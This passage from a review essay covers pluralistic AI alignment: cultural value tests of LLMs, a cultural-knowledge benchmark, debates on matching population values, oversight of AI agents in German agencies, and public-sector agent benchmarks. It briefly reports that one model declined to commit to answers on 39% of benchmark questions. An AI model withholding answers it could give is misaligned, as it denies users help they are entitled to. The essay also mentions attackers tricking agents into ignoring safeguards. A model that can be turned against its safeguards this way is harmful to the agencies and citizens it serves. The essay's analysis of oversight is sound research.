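If models are best at prediction, the earlier study's scores from imagined interviews may overstate how well a model's ordinary answers suit local users. But English is the only language the two studies share, so Wedgwood and colleagues' results cannot confirm or overturn the earlier findings for Danish, Dutch and Portuguese.

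In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested advice, which is closer to ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were asked for help with ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The questions covered ten countries, and two other models rated the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). With the user's country stated in both cases, switching from English to the local language moved Claude's advice 0.14 points towards collectivism and Gemini's 0.14 towards individualism. GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. These effects are small, and after correcting for testing three models, Claude's would be borderline and Gemini's would not be significant. The results give no sign that the local language has a dependable effect.

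Jeripity Venkata also reports that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local values. That figure is less reliable, because it subtracts a rescaled survey average from a rating of advice, and a score of 3 may not mean the same thing on both scales. For arranged marriage, the survey question was about divorce.

### Knowing a culture and sharing its values

A model could know a great deal about a country without reflecting its people's opinions. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of knowledge with 1,064 questions in 11 languages, on subjects such as customs, history and idioms. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources, and each has one correct answer. The researchers ran each of 21 models five times and scored them on a measure that penalises both wrong answers and frequent refusals to commit to an answer.

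The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 68.7 out of 100 overall, with 70.7 in Portuguese but 52.8 in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67.3 in Portuguese and only 11.3 in Chinese. It declined to give a definite answer to 39% of all questions, so its low scores may partly reflect caution. Question difficulty also varied by language, so it is safer to compare models within one language than to compare scores across languages. Rankings also differed between tests. Among the models compared, one version of Qwen 3.5 came second on an English test of general facts but eighth on *MSQA*.

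Chen and colleagues also say that multilingual does not mean multicultural, but they treat cultural knowledge as necessary for alignment, though not sufficient. OpenAI's scores on their test rose in all 11 languages between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, from 45.4 to 55.6 overall. Rystrøm and colleagues did not find this kind of progress for values. Finding out whether a model that knows more about Portuguese customs also gives answers closer to Portuguese opinion would require both kinds of test on the same models.

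## Pluralism, democratic legitimacy and AI in government

In 2022, a year before his audit of Delphi, Rystrøm wrote *Low-key Longtermism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about how to win public consent for decisions that shape the future. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is one of the most important moral priorities. Longtermists worry especially about existential risks, such as engineered pandemics or hostile AI, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

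### A better future for our grandchildren

Rystrøm observed that longtermism was still a fringe belief, and that even the parents of effective altruists seldom shared it. He thought the way its supporters present it might be part of the reason. Newcomers face hard questions about utilitarianism or frightening arguments about extinction, and the talk of probabilities soon gets abstract. He suggested a gentler message, such as the slogan "Create a better future for our grandchildren". Most people's grandchildren will live through roughly the next 30 to 100 years, a period long enough for risks from AI and biotechnology to matter but near enough to picture. He also pointed to older traditions with a similar message, such as the Haudenosaunee principle of considering how a decision will affect the next seven generations.

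Rystrøm wanted people to support protecting the future in the broad, mild way that Danes support action on climate change. Danes of all parties accept that climate change is man-made and important, though the right prefers markets and the left regulation. Most haven't given up meat or flying, but they are glad that others work on the problem and disapprove of politicians who neglect it. Rystrøm knew this went against the habits of effective altruists, who would rather have one fully committed person than ten who are each 10% committed.

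He expected three benefits. The first was democratic legitimacy, which he considered essential as longtermists gained influence over how governments control AI. Popular support would also make it easier to get politicians to act and countries to cooperate. The second was a wider pool of talent, because people who want to do good with their careers may otherwise find AI safety too strange and choose climate change or global health instead. The third was that longtermists could more easily explain their work to friends and family.

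Rystrøm also answered several objections. One was that a popular movement would lose its intensity and its openness to odd ideas. He replied that his proposal was a branding strategy and that the core organisations would carry on as before. A more serious danger was that the issue would become partisan, as climate change and pandemic policy had in the United States. He accepted the risk, but thought these decisions too important to keep out of democratic debate, and preferred a broad base of support to solutions that seemed to come from a small elite. Some readers might object to another "ism", but he meant the term only as shorthand for discussing strategy. He acknowledged that changing people's minds was difficult, but thought the success of the climate movement showed that it was possible.

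A commenter called James liked the idea of longtermism having mass appeal, but thought that the effort needed to bring it to the level of climate change would have an "abysmal" return. James suggested that if the main benefit was more talent, it might be more efficient to look for talented people directly. James also pointed out that the slogan sounded a little like a white supremacist one.

Rystrøm conceded that much of the plan's appeal was that it would make life nicer for effective altruists, and that there were cheaper ways to do that. He called the third benefit a "nice to have" and the resemblance between the slogans unfortunate. On talent, he argued that mass appeal would work better if it is hard to predict who will make a difference, but he was unsure whether it is. He mainly defended his point about legitimacy, by which he meant bringing long-term policies within the Overton window,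 which would make all other policy work more effective, rather than using the number of supporters to pressure politicians.

That is a weak kind of legitimacy. People can favour a better future for their grandchildren without agreeing to any particular rule for AI, just as Danes who agree about the climate disagree about what to do. Rystrøm also said that ideally nobody outside the core of the movement would need to know what "low-key longtermism" meant. The public would then support a goal while a small group kept choosing the means, which is close to the perception he wanted to avoid. If these issues should be discussed democratically, as he argued, people would need a say in the policies too.

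### Matching a population's values

In the conclusion of their 2025 values paper, Rystrøm and colleagues call for techniques that align models with distributions of values instead of single points, and for "meaningful participation from diverse communities" in developing the models. They mention PRISM and Aya as progress. PRISM is a dataset of the preferences that a diverse group of people expressed in conversations with models, though mostly in English. Aya is a collection of instructions in many languages for training models to follow requests.

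There is a good case for matching a model to the distribution of people's views, because this keeps minority views in proportion to their support. It also gives outsiders a public record to check the model against, so they don't have to rely on a company's claims about whose values it reflects.

But a model that reproduces a population's views also reproduces its prejudices. One of the paper's survey topics is whether men make better political leaders than women. If 30% of a population thinks they do, a perfectly matched model would take that side in about three conversations out of ten, and training it never to do so would make it match the population less closely. A developer could exclude such topics, but would then need some standard other than public opinion to decide which ones.

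This objection applies more to matching public opinion as a goal than to measuring the match. Someone who wants a model to reject sexism can still use the comparison to see where the model departs from public opinion, and then ask whether its developers intended that. Rystrøm and colleagues mostly use the comparison this way, although they treat a closer match as a goal when they call for better techniques.

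A national average can also hide minorities. To take an invented example, suppose that a minority makes up 10% of a country and that 80% of its members support some practice, compared with 20% of everyone else. National support is then:

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%

A model that supports the practice 26% of the time exactly matches the country's overall level of support, but it is 6 percentage points away from the majority group and 54 points away from the minority. Rystrøm and colleagues recognise this kind of problem and suggest that researchers may need to study alignment at several levels.

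A survey may include too few members of a minority to estimate their values reliably, and any one person belongs to several groups that disagree. The model would also have to be told which groups a user belongs to or infer them, and inferring them from a name or dialect risks stereotyping the user. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest exploring explicit personalisation, which could let users state what they want, but many people would never change the default.

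The demand for participation could help here, but it can also conflict with the demand for matching. Surveys record what people think about abortion or religion, which may differ from what they want an AI system to say about those subjects. A Dane who opposes abortion might still want a chatbot to stay neutral on it. If developers asked a representative group of citizens to set rules for a model, the group might well choose answers that differ considerably from the survey data. Rystrøm and colleagues don't say whether the group's choices or the survey data should then take priority. Participation seems the better guide, since it lets people decide which of their society's opinions a model should repeat, but it needs a procedure for settling disagreements among the participants.

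### Managing disagreement instead

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), a group based mostly at Google DeepMind, focus mainly on such procedures in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome …*. They present the essay as their own opinion, not the company's. They criticise what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single ethics. They think much work on AI alignment implicitly relies on this idea. One example is coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

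Leibo and colleagues treat disagreement as permanent. They argue that diverse societies hold together through courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise, which work even when people's values remain very different. Members of opposing parties can pass laws together because they follow the rules of the legislature, and a person may accept an unwelcome ruling because the court reached it properly. They therefore ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values.

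It proposes four principles for AI systems:

- contextual grounding, which means giving a system enough information about where it is and whom it serves
- community customisation, which lets communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society
- continual adaptation, which means updating a system's behaviour as people approve or disapprove of it
- polycentric governance, which divides decisions among users, app developers, platforms and regulators

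Leibo and colleagues argue that a single system meant for every setting, however capable, has to be bland enough for the strictest one. A comedy-writing assistant, for example, could risk a mildly offensive joke that would be out of place in technical support.

Leibo and colleagues' criticism of convergence does not really apply to Rystrøm and colleagues, who also expect people to go on disagreeing. But matching a distribution of opinions still gives a model one target for each population, and reproducing a disagreement does not settle it. If a religious school and a secular parent disagree about what a tutoring system should teach, a system that takes each side in proportion to its national support does not help them. Leibo and colleagues would instead let different communities have different systems and leave disputes between them to institutions.

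Customising systems for each community moves the problem of minorities from the nation to the community. A community's leaders may set norms that many of its members dislike, and a woman in a patriarchal community could be worse off with a customised system than with a national one. The limits set by the wider society are meant to prevent abuses, but people disagree about those limits too. Leibo and colleagues accept this, and defend such limits as practical rules that protect coexistence rather than as timeless truths. They also don't assume that people will converge even on factual questions, though they allow that better information can resolve some disputes. This is a weak basis for a system that gives medical advice. They argue by analogy with human institutions and offer no experiment showing that decentralised AI would produce less conflict.

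### Overseeing AI agents in German agencies

Government has less room for customised norms, because a tax office has to apply the same law to everyone. Rystrøm's two papers on government are about what public bodies would need before they could safely use AI agents. Neither discusses pluralistic alignment, so the connection is this report's inference. It rests on the paper on benchmarks, where Rystrøm and colleagues note that an agent compiling evidence for a policy document makes many small decisions about what to include and how to present it. If the underlying model has a slant, those decisions could carry it into a briefing that officials take to be neutral.

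The earlier paper, by Schmitz and colleagues, is about oversight. From existing research, they identify five dimensions of governance that agencies need to cover:

- **Implementation across departments:** An agency has to decide who is responsible for each part of a system that several departments share.
- **Visibility:** Staff need a record of which agents are in use and a way to monitor them in real time, so that they can step in.
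- **Evaluation:** Before deployment, the agency should test the whole system on its actual tasks and compare it with the way people do the work now.
- **Security:** Agents create new openings for attackers, who may trick a model into ignoring its safeguards or use it to extract data.
- **Auditing:** Independent auditors should check that the other measures meet proper standards.

To see how well current structures could do this, Schmitz interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. They described a system built around separate approvals. Data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility each have their own unit or officer, often with the power to veto a project. Project teams consult these reviewers when something changes, such as a move from prototype to wider use, and oversight mostly ends once the reviewers approve. Some officials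 said they cut back their projects in advance to avoid trouble with them. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents would worsen three existing challenges. The first is continuous oversight. An agent may take many actions quickly, and a unit that reviews a project only at set points cannot keep up. The second is expertise, because the people who monitor and evaluate an agent must understand both the technology and the work it does. The third is coordination, since agents can use tools and databases that belong to different departments, which makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

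Schmitz and colleagues recommend central coordination, with much of the daily oversight moved to the departments that use the agents. Interviewees who had worked in mixed teams of this kind reported more successful projects. They also want developers to design the controls with non-technical staff, in language those staff use, and to arrange for people to take over where old or partly manual systems hide some of what an agent does.

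The plan depends heavily on staff who are already short of time. Interviewees said that workloads were often very high, that digital skills were generally low outside specialist units, and that staff saw extra duties such as overseeing faulty tools as a burden. Without more training and time, staff might approve whatever the agent produces. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that the technology may influence its overseers, so they would keep some central oversight.

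They say they found "strong evidence" that current structures face severe challenges, which is too much to conclude from six interviews. The officials were volunteers from a course on AI that Schmitz helped to run, and most people on the course did not take part, often for security or privacy reasons. The interviews dealt mainly with existing digital projects, and the interviewer had to explain what an agent was before asking what might change. The interviews are good evidence of how these agencies handled digital projects in 2025, but any conclusions about the effect of agents are forecasts.

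### Benchmarks for public administration

Agencies could start evaluating an AI agent with published benchmarks. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm and colleagues drew on seven theories, mostly about public administration and automation, to work out what a benchmark for public sector use should include. It should test a whole process of linked tasks, since an early mistake can spoil later steps. The tasks and data should be realistic, and the tasks should either be specific to the public sector or have the same requirements as public sector work. The benchmark should also report what the agent costs to run and how fairly it treats different groups.

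The emphasis on whole processes comes partly from past failures, such as the Dutch benefits scandal and Michigan's MIDAS system for detecting unemployment fraud. Researchers who have studied these cases often blame too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it. Fairness is harder to define because it depends on the task. For sorting job applications, it may mean equal performance across groups, but for medical diagnosis it may matter more that performance is good enough for every group. The review checked only whether a benchmark reported some measure of fairness, not whether that measure suited the task.

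A keyword search found just over 1,300 papers, and a language model labelled them against the criteria. No benchmark met all the criteria. About 21% of the papers reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one paper reported both. Only eight benchmarks covered a whole process specific to the public sector, in areas such as court administration, climate finance and logistics.

To check the model's labels, the researchers labelled 54 papers by hand, with two people assigned to each. The table shows the results. Agreement again runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

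| Criterion | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and model | Met, according to people | Met, according to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole process | 0.63 | 0.29 | 8.8% | 27.3% |
| Realistic | 0.73 | 0.58 | 46.9% | 63.6% |
| Public sector | 0.73 | 0.79 | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Cost | 0.64 | 1.00 | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| Fairness | 0.48 | 0.79 | 8.8% | 9.1% |

Rystrøm and colleagues argue that labelling errors do not threaten their main result, because the model generally marked criteria as met more often than the human labellers did. That is true for whole processes and realism, but the model marked public-sector relevance less often and cost slightly less often. It may therefore have missed some relevant benchmarks, although the difference is only a few papers in this small sample. The finding that no benchmark meets every criterion is safer, because such a benchmark would have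 to report both cost and fairness, and the model found only one paper that did.

The standard is also demanding. Rystrøm and colleagues describe an ideal without considering how much work it would take to build, and they accept that general tests can measure skills that matter in government. They recommend using the criteria to judge how much an agency can learn from a benchmark, and treating any unmet criterion as a limit on where the benchmark's results apply.

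The criteria omit political neutrality, although the paper's introduction lists it among the requirements for public bodies. An agent could be cheap, accurate and equally good for every group of applicants, yet regularly favour one side when it summarises disputes for a minister. Rystrøm and colleagues describe cost and fairness as a starting point and expect agencies to add measures for their own uses. Their example of a good fairness measure is MAPS, a benchmark of how well agents perform in 11 languages, and this is the part of the paper closest to his work on values. MAPS could show that an agent serves Danish speakers worse than English speakers, but detecting a political slant in its Danish briefings would require a different test, in which readers from several sides judge whether the agent represented their views fairly.
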